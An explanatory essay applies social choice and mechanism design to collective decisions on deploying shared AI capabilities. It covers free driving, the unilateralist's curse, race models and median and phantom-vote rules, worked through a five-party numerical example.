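# Collective decisions on how far to deploy shared AI capabilities

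## The problem: one level, many parties, private information

Some AI capabilities affect everyone once anyone deploys them, so people who want different levels of deployment have to live with the same one. Choosing that level is a collective choice problem, a subject that goes back to Condorcet's and Borda's work on voting in the eighteenth century.

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies raised the question in public. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing how fast companies improve their models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Altman wrote the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted, that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people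 we are comfortable with AI becoming". He called this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. One missing detail is the procedure society would use to decide.

### Shared capabilities and their level

An AI capability is shared if its benefits and harms reach all parties, whoever deploys it. A party is anyone with a stake, whether a person, a group, a developer or a government. Finding flaws in widely used software is one such capability. Once a company releases a model that can do this, attackers may use it against hospitals in countries that never asked for it, but those hospitals also benefit if defenders find and patch the flaws first. A tool that summarises contracts, by contrast, matters mainly to the firms that buy it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of coordination failures, describes the risks of powerful AI in general as affecting everyone, regardless of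 who develops it.

Shared harm differs a little from the textbook case of pollution, in which a factory's owner profits and strangers downstream are harmed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence as one in which a catastrophe hits every player equally, including the one that caused it. A developer that understands this has a level of deployment it would rather not exceed, though that level may be much higher than other parties would choose.

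The closest existing theory comes from climate policy. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied the injection of reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Every country gets the same amount of cooling, but a country with failing harvests may want more of it than one that fears a change in its rainfall. Economists call something a "public good" if nobody can be shut out of it and almost everyone wants more of it, and they call its opposite a "public bad". Weitzman coined "gob" for something that is good for some parties and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is, and a shared AI capability fits this definition.

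The level is the one quantity the parties have to settle, and it can take several forms. It can be breadth of access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment even if research continued. The level can also be the amount of computing power that data centre owners release for running a model, which limits how many copies can work at once. Or it can be a safety threshold, such as the safeguards Anthropic's policy requires before models pass specified points of capability and risk.

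OpenAI has in mind a ceiling on capability and has suggested perplexity as the unit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test set, and put its recent models below 0.8. A ceiling on capability would therefore set a minimum log-perplexity. A higher setting can mean less deployment in other cases too, as with a stricter safety test. From here on, a higher level means more deployment, whatever the unit.

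Some proposals concern how fast AI progresses instead of how far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that sets speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. A rate of progress can also serve as the level if all parties have to share one rate.

### Private values and private evidence

If the parties knew everything about one another, setting the level would take only arithmetic and an argument about fairness. But each party has two kinds of private information, and a procedure that works well for one kind can work badly for the other.

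A party's private values are how much it gains or loses at each level, which only that party knows. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety work, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Only OpenAI can say how large that cost was. A rival or a regulator has to rely on the company's own estimate, and a company that hopes for lenient treatment has a reason to give a high one.

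Private evidence is what only one party knows about facts that matter to all. OpenAI's perplexity figures were private evidence until the company published them. Pachocki links the recent drop below 0.8 to the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, so the figures are relevant to everyone's risk. Keeping them secret also had commercial value, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

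Parties can disagree because they have different information or because they have different interests, and sharing every fact would resolve only the first kind of disagreement. If two governments differ only because one of them has read an alarming test report, they will agree once both have read it. Splitting the difference between the informed and the uninformed view would be a mistake. Two governments that differ because one hosts the AI industry and the other only bears the risks will still disagree after reading the same report, so they need a way to reconcile their interests. The number of parties on each side also matters differently in the two cases. One laboratory with a decisive test result should outweigh four that never ran the test, but in a conflict of interests no party earns extra weight by being well informed about its own wishes.

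Both ideas appear early in the theory of voting. Condorcet held that one option is objectively best for society and that voters sometimes misjudge which one it is. *Condorcet's theory of voting* (1990) explains that, on his view, a voting rule should pick the option most likely to be best given the votes, so an election is a kind of statistical estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* accordingly treats aggregating judgments separately from aggregating preferences and welfare.

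Actual disputes over AI mix the two, and a party's values give it a motive to shade its evidence. A developer that would profit from a high level has an incentive to report that its model is safe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Providers know their own data, model weights and training methods, while regulators usually see only outputs, and providers can exploit this difference strategically. The paper describes how a provider with two models that both fail a carelessly written requirement may pass by switching between them at random, although neither model has improved.

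### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a rule that turns the parties' reports or votes into a level and, in some cases, payments. The definition derives from the work of Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field of mechanism design. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) explains that participants send messages, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Majority votes and auctions both fit the definition.

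The designer wants a certain outcome for each state of the parties' private information. Singh and colleagues give the standard notation for a single participant. The private information is θ, and the target is f(θ), the outcome the designer would choose if θ were public. The mechanism offers a set of possible messages, and the designer chooses a function g that turns the message into an outcome. The participant then chooses the message s* that serves it best, and the mechanism succeeds if g(s*) = f(θ) for every θ.

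An example from the Nobel text shows how private information can prevent worthwhile sales. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy. Each knows only what the piano is worth to them. A sale is worthwhile whenever the piano is worth more to Peter. Suppose they name prices simultaneously and, if his is higher, trade at the price halfway between. If both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would happen. But Erika gains by naming a little more than her true value, because she loses only sales that would have brought her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. Peter names less than his true value for the same reason. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by more than 1/4. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales therefore fail to happen, even though both have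 behaved reasonably. No other mechanism that leaves both of them free to walk away does better on average.

This is why mechanisms that reward honesty are of interest. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the other parties do. A weaker standard requires only that honesty be each party's best policy when the others are honest too. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies strategy-proofness to the shaping of AI systems and shows that it can require discarding information. To stop participants from gaining by exaggeration, its mechanisms record only whether each participant is for or against each decision, not how strongly they feel.

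The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to search through every conceivable rule. If a mechanism achieves a goal when its participants act in their own interest, then so does some direct mechanism, which asks the parties for their private information and makes honest answers their best choice. So if no direct mechanism of this kind achieves the goal, no more elaborate mechanism will either.

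Strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when preferences are single-peaked. A party's ideal level is the one it likes best, given what it stands to gain and lose. Its preferences are single-peaked if, on either side of that ideal, it likes levels less the further away they are. A party with ideal level 4 then prefers 5 to 7 and 3 to 1. The definition doesn't determine whether it prefers 3 to 7, because those levels lie on opposite sides of the ideal. Single-peakedness is plausible for many questions of "how much", but it can fail. For example, a government's preferences would have two peaks if it accepted a capability that everyone has or one that nobody has, but most disliked a middling level at which only its rivals have access.

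The efficient level is the one that maximises the sum of all parties' net benefits. It can leave some parties worse off than no deployment would, as long as the others gain more than those parties lose. Economists also use "efficient" in a weaker sense, called Pareto efficiency, for an outcome where no party can gain without another losing. This criterion seldom settles a dispute over the level, because nearly every candidate level meets it.

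### Five parties on a scale from 0 to 10

Take five parties with ideal levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10. Party 1 might be a country with little AI industry and fragile infrastructure, and party 10 a developer with a product to sell. If q is the level and a is a party's ideal level, the party's net benefit is

a·q − q²/2.

The first term is the gain, which grows steadily with deployment and faster for parties with a high a. The second is the harm, which is the same for everyone at a given level and grows with the square of that level. An extra bit of deployment is worth a − q to the party, which is positive when q is below a and negative when q is above it. The net benefit therefore peaks at q = a and falls symmetrically on either side, so these preferences are single-peaked. It returns to zero at q = 2a, and beyond that the party would be better off with no deployment.

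The five parties' net benefits sum to 25q − 2.5q². This total is highest where 25 − 5q = 0, so the efficient level is q = 5, which gives a total net benefit of 62.5.

| Party (ideal level) | Net benefit at its own ideal level | Net benefit at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Sum | 92.5 | 62.5 |

If each party could have its own ideal level, the benefits would total 92.5. Because the capability is shared, the parties must agree on one level, and the total at level 5 is 62.5, which is 30 less. The loss is also spread unevenly. Compared with level 0, level 5 leaves parties 1 and 2 worse off by 7.5 and 2.5, while the other three gain 72.5 between them. The winners could compensate the losers more than seven times over, but the definition of efficiency doesn't require them to. Pareto efficiency doesn't help choose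 among levels 1 to 10, because moving up or down from any of them makes at least one party worse off.

An official who knew the five ideal levels could easily calculate the efficient level. But each party knows only its own ideal level, and all of them can guess how the official will use their answers.

The example leaves out private evidence. Its five parties agree about the harm, and news that the capability was more dangerous than they thought would change the harm term for all of them at once. The example also makes some assumptions that hold only loosely in real decisions.

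One assumption is that a single number captures what is at stake. In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as a yardstick but objected that it covers only pretraining, the first phase of building a model, and that differences in data and in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between companies. By his reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and nearly all the progress came from later phases. A capability ceiling measured in perplexity would not have limited that progress. A single number also leaves out safeguards. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how well to defend it. In this model, a regulator who can control deployment but not defences has to rely more on restricting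 deployment.

Adding up benefits also assumes that a unit of benefit counts equally whichever party receives it. If all of party 1's gains and losses double, the efficient level drops from 5 to about 4.3, although no one's ideal level has changed. The efficient level also depends on how each party's losses grow as the level moves away from its ideal. In Weitzman's model, each party loses a constant amount for every unit by which the level misses its ideal. If the penalties for too much and too little were equal, the efficient level for the same five parties would be 4. Weitzman's result requires the penalties to be identical for everyone, which he admits is a very strong assumption.

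The fixed list of parties is the assumption most open to political dispute. If only parties 8 and 10 were on it, the efficient level would be 9. At that level party 1 loses 31.5, party 2 loses 22.5 and even party 4 ends up below zero, but the sum leaves out these losses. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this objection to Amodei's September proposal, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the public at large, and put the choice of whether to build and deploy a system at all ahead of every other collective decision. They also propose setting the parties' weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with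 expert advisers. Such a council itself needs members, so someone has to draw up a first list before any mechanism can run.

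## What happens when each party decides alone

If nobody draws up that list, each party decides for itself and the result affects everyone. Any mechanism has to do better than this. Deciding alone goes wrong when the parties want different levels of deployment, and it can go wrong even when they all want the same thing but some misjudge the danger.

### The free driver

The familiar problem with uncoordinated action is free riding. Every country benefits when one cuts its carbon emissions, but only that country pays for the cuts, so each waits for the others and emissions fall too little. Weitzman studied a case with the opposite problem, a sunshade of reflective particles that would cool the planet. He cites a rough cost of eight billion dollars a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford by itself. A country that wants more cooling can add particles, and countries that wanted less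 get the extra cooling too. Weitzman calls this the free-driver problem, and it results in too much cooling.

In his model, each country can add as much as it likes at no cost, and nobody can remove what another has added. Suppose the five parties face a shared capability on these terms. At level 0, all of them want more deployment. Party 4 wants to stop at level 4 and party 8 at level 8, but party 10 keeps adding until level 10. Deployment stays there because nobody wants more and nobody can reduce it. The final level is always the highest ideal level, however many parties want less.

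| Party (ideal level) | Net benefit at level 5 | Net benefit at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.5 | −40 |
| 2 | −2.5 | −30 |
| 4 | 7.5 | −10 |
| 8 | 27.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Sum | 62.5 | 0 |

The total at level 10 is 0, the same as with no deployment. This is a coincidence, since the total would have been −36 if the party that wants the most deployment had wanted 12 instead of 10. Party 8 also does slightly better at level 10 than at the efficient level of 5, so it has no reason to help the others bring the level down.

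Free driving depends on a low cost of deployment, and the example shows how low. Suppose each unit costs c to the party that adds it. Party 10 then stops at 10 − c, because any further unit would cost it more than it gains. The efficient level falls only to 5 − c/5, because the cost of each unit is weighed against its benefits to all five parties. The two levels are equal when c is 6.25. Party 10 deploys too much if the cost is lower, but if it is higher the free-rider problem returns and party 10 deploys too little.

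Countries that cut emissions have to agree on who pays before they can agree on how much to cut. Weitzman sees one advantage in the free-driver case, because a group restraining a free driver has no costs to divide, so he thinks a vote on the level might be enough.

### When others can undo the action

The outcome changes if the other parties can reverse what the party that wants the highest level has done. If reversal is free, the level in Weitzman's model never settles, which he calls anarchy. Party 1 pulls the level down to 1, party 10 pushes it back up, and neither has a reason to stop.

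*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested both cases at the University of Bologna, in six sessions of 24 students. The students worked in pairs, each pair representing a country, although the instructions never mentioned the climate. In the main part, six pairs shared one level for 15 rounds. Two pairs had an ideal level of 2, two of 6 and two of 10, and everyone knew this. In each round a pair received 150 units of money. It paid 4 for every unit it added to the level and lost 10 for every unit by which the final level differed from its ideal. The efficient level was 6.

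In half of the sessions, the pairs could only add to the level. It averaged 9.8, and the pairs that wanted 10 did 86% of the adding. Total earnings were 82% of the maximum, close to the 87% that theory predicted. Nobody had private information about values, so free driving doesn't depend on secrecy and only requires the party that wants the most to know its own preference.

In the other sessions the pairs could also subtract, at the same price. The level averaged 5.97, almost exactly the efficient level of 6, but earnings fell to 34% of the maximum. Theory had predicted 67%, because pairs would waste money cancelling out each other's efforts. They wasted less on this than expected, but the level varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, at or below 0 in about 23%, and at 15 or more in about 16%. Even the pairs that wanted a level of 2 earned less than half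 what they had earned when nobody could subtract.

The experiment had only six groups in each condition, and pairs could not talk to each other, though talking might have steadied the level. The swings also shrank with practice, but they never disappeared. Still, the experiment is evidence against relying on the power to retaliate in place of an agreement. A government that can sabotage a rival's deployment may bring the average level closer to the efficient one but leave everyone, including itself, poorer.

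### The unilateralist's curse

Even parties that want the same thing and differ only in their evidence will act too often if each relies on its own judgment, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed.

In their model a project has a true value V, the same for everyone, and any one of N parties can carry it out on behalf of all. Each party's estimate equals V plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. A single party then holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that somebody acts is

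1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, such as the release of a model that would do more harm than good, and the parties' errors in estimating that value are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single party acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that at least one party acts is 29% with two parties, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

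In this model, the most optimistic party decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, even though no party is selfish and no party's estimate is biased. The largest of five errors averages about 1.16, enough to make a project worth −1 look as if it were worth 0.16. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it and overpay. Having many parties does no harm when a project is good, since one of them will almost certainly carry it out. If any single party can instead block a project, the bias is reversed and good projects fail.

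Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which parties in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. The parties might begin by sharing their data and reasoning, but this takes time, they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to disclose information.

A party can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has held back. Suppose five parties know that a project is worth either +1 or −1, with even odds, and four of them decide using their raw estimates. All four hold back with probability 50% if the project is bad, but only 0.06% if it is good. This outcome is therefore about 790 times more likely if the project is bad, and the fifth party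 would need an extremely favourable estimate to outweigh that. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* concludes that acting on one's own impression is not an equilibrium, so the curse affects only parties that are naive about their situation.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a party should be when project values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best threshold for acting is an estimated value of 0.54 with two parties and 1 with four. With four parties, that threshold cuts the chance that someone carries out a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But each party has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to use the same threshold, which Bostrom and colleagues doubt people can manage in practice.

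Their last remedy is for each party to keep its own opinion but defer in its actions. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since one person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. More realistic versions are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act only if one believes a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

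### Do people correct for it?

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of these games. A reward is in box A or box B, with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes, and is told the probability that the hint is right, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Players decide in advance how reliable a hint must be before they act on it. If they acted on every hint in favour of B, and all degrees of reliability were equally common, a group of three would open B in 57% of the rounds in which the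 reward was in A, and a group of ten in 94%.

Lewis and colleagues found that people often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others may know more. People also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to act even when acting looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. But when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high, their reluctance to take the blame reduces the excess. Decisions to release the most capable AI models often meet both conditions.

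### The case for lone actors

Many people who acted alone did a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted in an early draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

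Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. One failure people do remember began in 1859, when Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another reply is that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. That argument is weaker now that science rewards those who publish first. It also implies, as Bostrom and colleagues accept in their 2013 draft, that removing the curse alone could make matters worse wherever people are still too deferential.

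The best answer seems to come from a commenter on the forum post, who argues that Galileo and the Church had different values as well as different evidence, and that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. The curse concerns people who share a goal, so these cases are weak evidence about it. They bear more on who should count as a party. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

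Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters most when there is a small chance of extreme harm, in areas with little regulation, and with new technologies. His example is research on making flu viruses more dangerous. This research could end in disaster if terrorists used its methods or if a virus escaped, and he notes that escapes are not uncommon even from high-security laboratories. The most capable AI models arguably meet all three conditions.

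### How well the models fit AI

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run, is close to Weitzman's irreversible case. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Once others have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor any government can recall every copy. Access through a company's servers is easier to reverse, because the company can switch it off and its government may be able to order it to. Parties elsewhere usually can't do either, but they can reduce the harm, for instance by patching the flaws a model can find, so most real cases lie between Weitzman's two extremes.

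Training a frontier model is expensive, which limits the number of parties that can act. This weakens the curse. With two parties instead of five, the chance that someone carries out the project worth −1 falls from 58% to 29%. The expense has less effect on free driving, because a developer pays for training once, however widely it then deploys the model. In the five-party example, party 10 gains 50 by deploying at its ideal level, party 8 gains 32 and party 4 gains 8. A one-off cost of 40 would deter everyone except party 10, which would still choose level 10.

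The few parties that can act will also tend to be those most optimistic about the project. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some parties may be unable to act because they thought the project a bad idea and never developed the means. The number of parties that can act stays small only until somebody publishes the model's weights. After that, anyone with enough computing power can use the model in ways its developer would have refused.

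Two other assumptions of the curse model are doubtful for AI. One overstates the risk of a harmful release, and the other understates it. The first is that the parties' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and run similar tests. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the harmful model would be 16%, the same as for a single developer. The second is that everybody acts for the common good. If each of the five expected a private gain of 0.5 from a release, it would go ahead whenever it estimated the value to society at more than −0.5. With independent errors, the chance that at least one releases the harmful model would then rise from 58% to 84%.

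### Races and disclosure

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds the fear of falling behind, which neither earlier model includes. In its model, each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals', but advancing the frontier exposes all firms to a common disaster. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. If firms can't reliably observe whether the others have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first.

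*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that firms or governments in a race aren't always safer when they know more about each other. It models states racing to introduce a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, and each state can perform better in the race by giving up some safety. The model compares what happens when capabilities are unknown, known only to each state itself, or public.

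States that learn through disclosure that they are far apart compete less, since taking extra risks is unlikely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge keeps a state from wrongly believing that it is behind and starting a dangerous race to catch up. But states that learn they are almost level have more reason to cut corners. Races in which a small lead makes victory much more likely are usually already the most dangerous.

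Publishing capability scores, as OpenAI did with its perplexity figures, could therefore calm a race that has a clear leader but intensify a close one. With AI, it is hard to share evidence of danger without also revealing capability, which makes sharing it less safe than it would otherwise be. If a developer publishes a test showing that its model can break into well-defended networks, every party has a reason for caution, but rivals also learn how far the developer has got.

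## Voting on the level: the median and larger majorities

The simplest alternative to letting each party act alone is to ask every party which level it wants and combine the answers by a rule that everyone knows in advance, without any payments. How good the result is depends on the rule, because the parties will choose their answers with it in mind.

### Averaging the reports

Averaging the parties' reported ideal levels gives some parties a reason to misreport. In the five-party example, honest reports average to 5, which is also the efficient level. But party 8 finds 5 too low and can raise the average to 5.4 by reporting 10. Party 4 finds 5 too high and can lower the average to 4.2 by reporting 0. Parties 1 and 2 have the same reason to report 0.

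Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out where the exaggeration ends. If the average would be at or above a party's ideal level even when it reports 0, the party reports 0. If the average would be too low even when it reports 10, it reports 10. Otherwise, it gives the report between 0 and 10 that makes the average equal its ideal level. Renault and Trannoy prove that only one level can result when every party does this. In the example, parties 8 and 10 report 10, the other three report 0, and the average is 4.

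The total net benefit at level 4 is 60, close to the maximum of 62.5, so exaggeration does little damage here. But this result depends on the parties knowing one another's preferences. Suppose party 4 expects parties 1 and 2 to report 0, party 10 to report 10 and party 8 to report honestly. It then reports 2 to bring the average to 4. If party 8 reports 10 instead, the level is 4.4.

A worse problem is that the result depends on where the scale ends. If the parties could report anything up to 20, parties 8 and 10 would both report 20 and the level would be 8, even though nobody's ideal level had changed. A quantity like computing power has no natural maximum, so whoever drew up the ballot would have a large influence on the outcome.

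Renault and Trannoy nevertheless see a use for averaging, because it protects minorities. Suppose three parties want level 0 and two want level 10. A majority vote gives 0, so the two have no influence. Averaging gives 4, even if everyone exaggerates, and 4 is the efficient level in this example. Ontario and Saskatchewan do something similar with property taxes. Each household chooses whether its tax goes to the public school board or a separate one, so the money is divided according to an average of the households' choices, weighted by the share of the tax each household pays.

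### The median rule

Under the median rule, the parties send in the same reports, but the official sorts them from lowest to highest and picks the one in the middle. Reports of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 give level 4.

No party can gain by misreporting. Party 8 wants a higher level than 4, but any report above 4 still leaves two reports below 4 and two above, so the level does not change. A report below 4 would lower the level. If party 8 reports 3, for example, the sorted list becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and the level falls to 3. Parties 1 and 2 want a lower level but can only raise it, and party 4 already has the level it wants. The argument holds whatever the others report, so no party has to guess their reports, and it assumes only that preferences are single-peaked.

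Groups can't manipulate the median either. Weitzman notes that this holds for a wider class of rules that includes the median. Parties 8 and 10 can't raise the level by coordinating their reports. They would need help from a party that wants 4 or less, and that party would be worse off if it helped. This protection disappears if they can pay for the help.

The median also has a democratic justification. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes between pairs of options have a consistent winner when preferences are single-peaked. In the example, level 4 beats any higher level with the votes of parties 1, 2 and 4, and any lower level with the votes of parties 4, 8 and 10. A committee that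 kept voting on amendments would therefore end up at 4 without calculating the median.

In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) derive the median rule without assuming that anyone lies. An official who knows only each party's ideal level doesn't know how that party ranks the other levels. They therefore look for rules that meet two conditions. The chosen level must never lose a majority vote to another level, however the parties rank the levels other than their ideals, and it must not move when the most extreme reports change. The median is the only Pareto-efficient rule that meets both conditions.

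Insensitivity to extremes is also the median's main weakness. If party 10 wanted level 100, and stood to gain accordingly, the median would still be 4. With three parties at 0 and two at 10, the median is 0 and the total net benefit is 0, whereas level 4 would have produced 40. Ignoring how far the parties are from the middle gives them no reason to misreport their preferences, but it discards information that the efficient level depends on.

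With an even number of parties, there are two middle reports. If party 4 withdrew, they would be 2 and 8. Always taking the lower one is strategy-proof, and so is always taking the higher one. Averaging the two isn't, because party 2 could lower the result from 5 to 4.5 by reporting 0. Parties can also gain by increasing their number. If three developers with ideal level 10 replaced party 10, the median would rise from 4 to 8.

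People may also misreport because they don't see that honesty is their best strategy. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) applies a stricter test devised by the economist Shengwu Li. Under this test, honesty is obviously best only if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. The median fails this test. If party 4 is honest and all the others report 10, the level is 10, which is worse for party 4 than the level of 4 it would get if it lied and all the others reported 4.

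Among rules that always pick the report at the same place in the sorted list, only those that pick the lowest or the highest pass. An official could apply the lowest-report rule by slowly raising a proposed level from 0 until someone objects. Each party would only have to object when the level reached its ideal, which is easy to understand. But in the example the level would stop at 1, where the total net benefit is 22.5.

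### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when parties may rank three or more options in any order, the only strategy-proof rules under which every option can win are dictatorships, in which one party decides. Other strategy-proof rules become possible when preferences are single-peaked, and the economist Hervé Moulin described them in 1980.

His theorem states that a rule for n parties is strategy-proof, treats all parties alike, and is Pareto efficient if and only if it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed votes. The designer chooses these fixed votes, known as phantom votes, in advance.

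Such rules are strategy-proof because phantoms are fixed reports, so the argument for the ordinary median still applies. The converse is harder to prove, but *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) gives the intuition. Suppose a party reports less than the final level. Under a strategy-proof rule, the level must stay the same if that party reports 0 instead, since otherwise some party could gain by exaggerating. Likewise, a party that reports more than the final level can report the maximum without changing the result. The rule is therefore fully determined by the levels it produces when every party reports either 0 or the maximum. With five parties, the four phantoms are the levels that result when one, two, three or four parties report 10 and the rest report 0.

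| Phantom votes | Level in the five-party example | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | picks the lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | picks the second-lowest report |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | picks the ordinary median |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | picks the second-highest report |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | stays at 3 unless all reports are on the same side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | balances the sizes of opposing groups |

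Moving phantoms towards 0 makes the rule more cautious without giving anyone a reason to lie about their preferred level. Placing them all at one level in the middle makes that level the default, which the parties can leave only unanimously.

The evenly spread phantoms in the last row connect the median with averaging. Renault and Trannoy's formula for averaging with equal weights is the median of the ideal levels and these phantoms. A group that likes the protection averaging gives to minorities can therefore use this median to get the same result from honest reports. Jennings and colleagues show that evenly spread phantoms give the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that if two of five parties report 10 and the rest report 0, the level is two fifths of the way up the scale. No other strategy-proof rule does better on average when losses grow with the square of the distance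 from a party's ideal, as in the five-party example, and ideal levels are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. But the result can depend on where the scale ends, which it does not when phantoms are placed only at the two extremes.

Moulin's theorem assumes that each party names a single level, but a government unsure about a model's risks might prefer to name a range. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) studies rules that combine ranges into a range, and finds that the choice of rules is narrower than for single levels. With an odd number of parties, the only efficient, strategy-proof rule that treats the parties equally takes the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends. With an even number, no rule has all three properties.

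### Weitzman's theorem

Weitzman's theorem links how cautious the voting rule is to how much harm mistakes do. He devised it for the free-driver problem, but it holds for any single level that everyone must share.

Suppose that a party with ideal level a loses λ for every unit by which the actual level q is too high, and 1 − λ for every unit by which it is too low:

loss = λ(q − a) if q is at or above a

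loss = (1 − λ)(a − q) if q is below a.

A λ above 1/2 means too much deployment is worse than too little. The parties vote on pairs of levels. Raising the level takes at least a share θ of the votes, and lowering it takes at least 1 − θ. A level is an equilibrium if it beats or ties every other level under this rule. Weitzman proves that, when θ equals λ, a level is an equilibrium if and only if it minimises the parties' total loss. When λ is 1/2, the equilibrium is the ordinary median.

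He proposes λ = 3/4 for cooling the planet, which makes too much cooling three times as bad as too little. In the five-party example, raising the level then takes four votes and lowering it takes two. A proposal to go from 1 to 2 passes with four votes, but a proposal to go from 2 to 3 fails because only parties 4, 8 and 10 favour it. Only party 1 would vote to go back from 2 to 1. If the level started at 4, parties 1 and 2 could lower it to 2 on their own. The parties therefore settle on level 2, where their total loss is 4.75, compared with 5 at level 1 and 6.25 at level 4.

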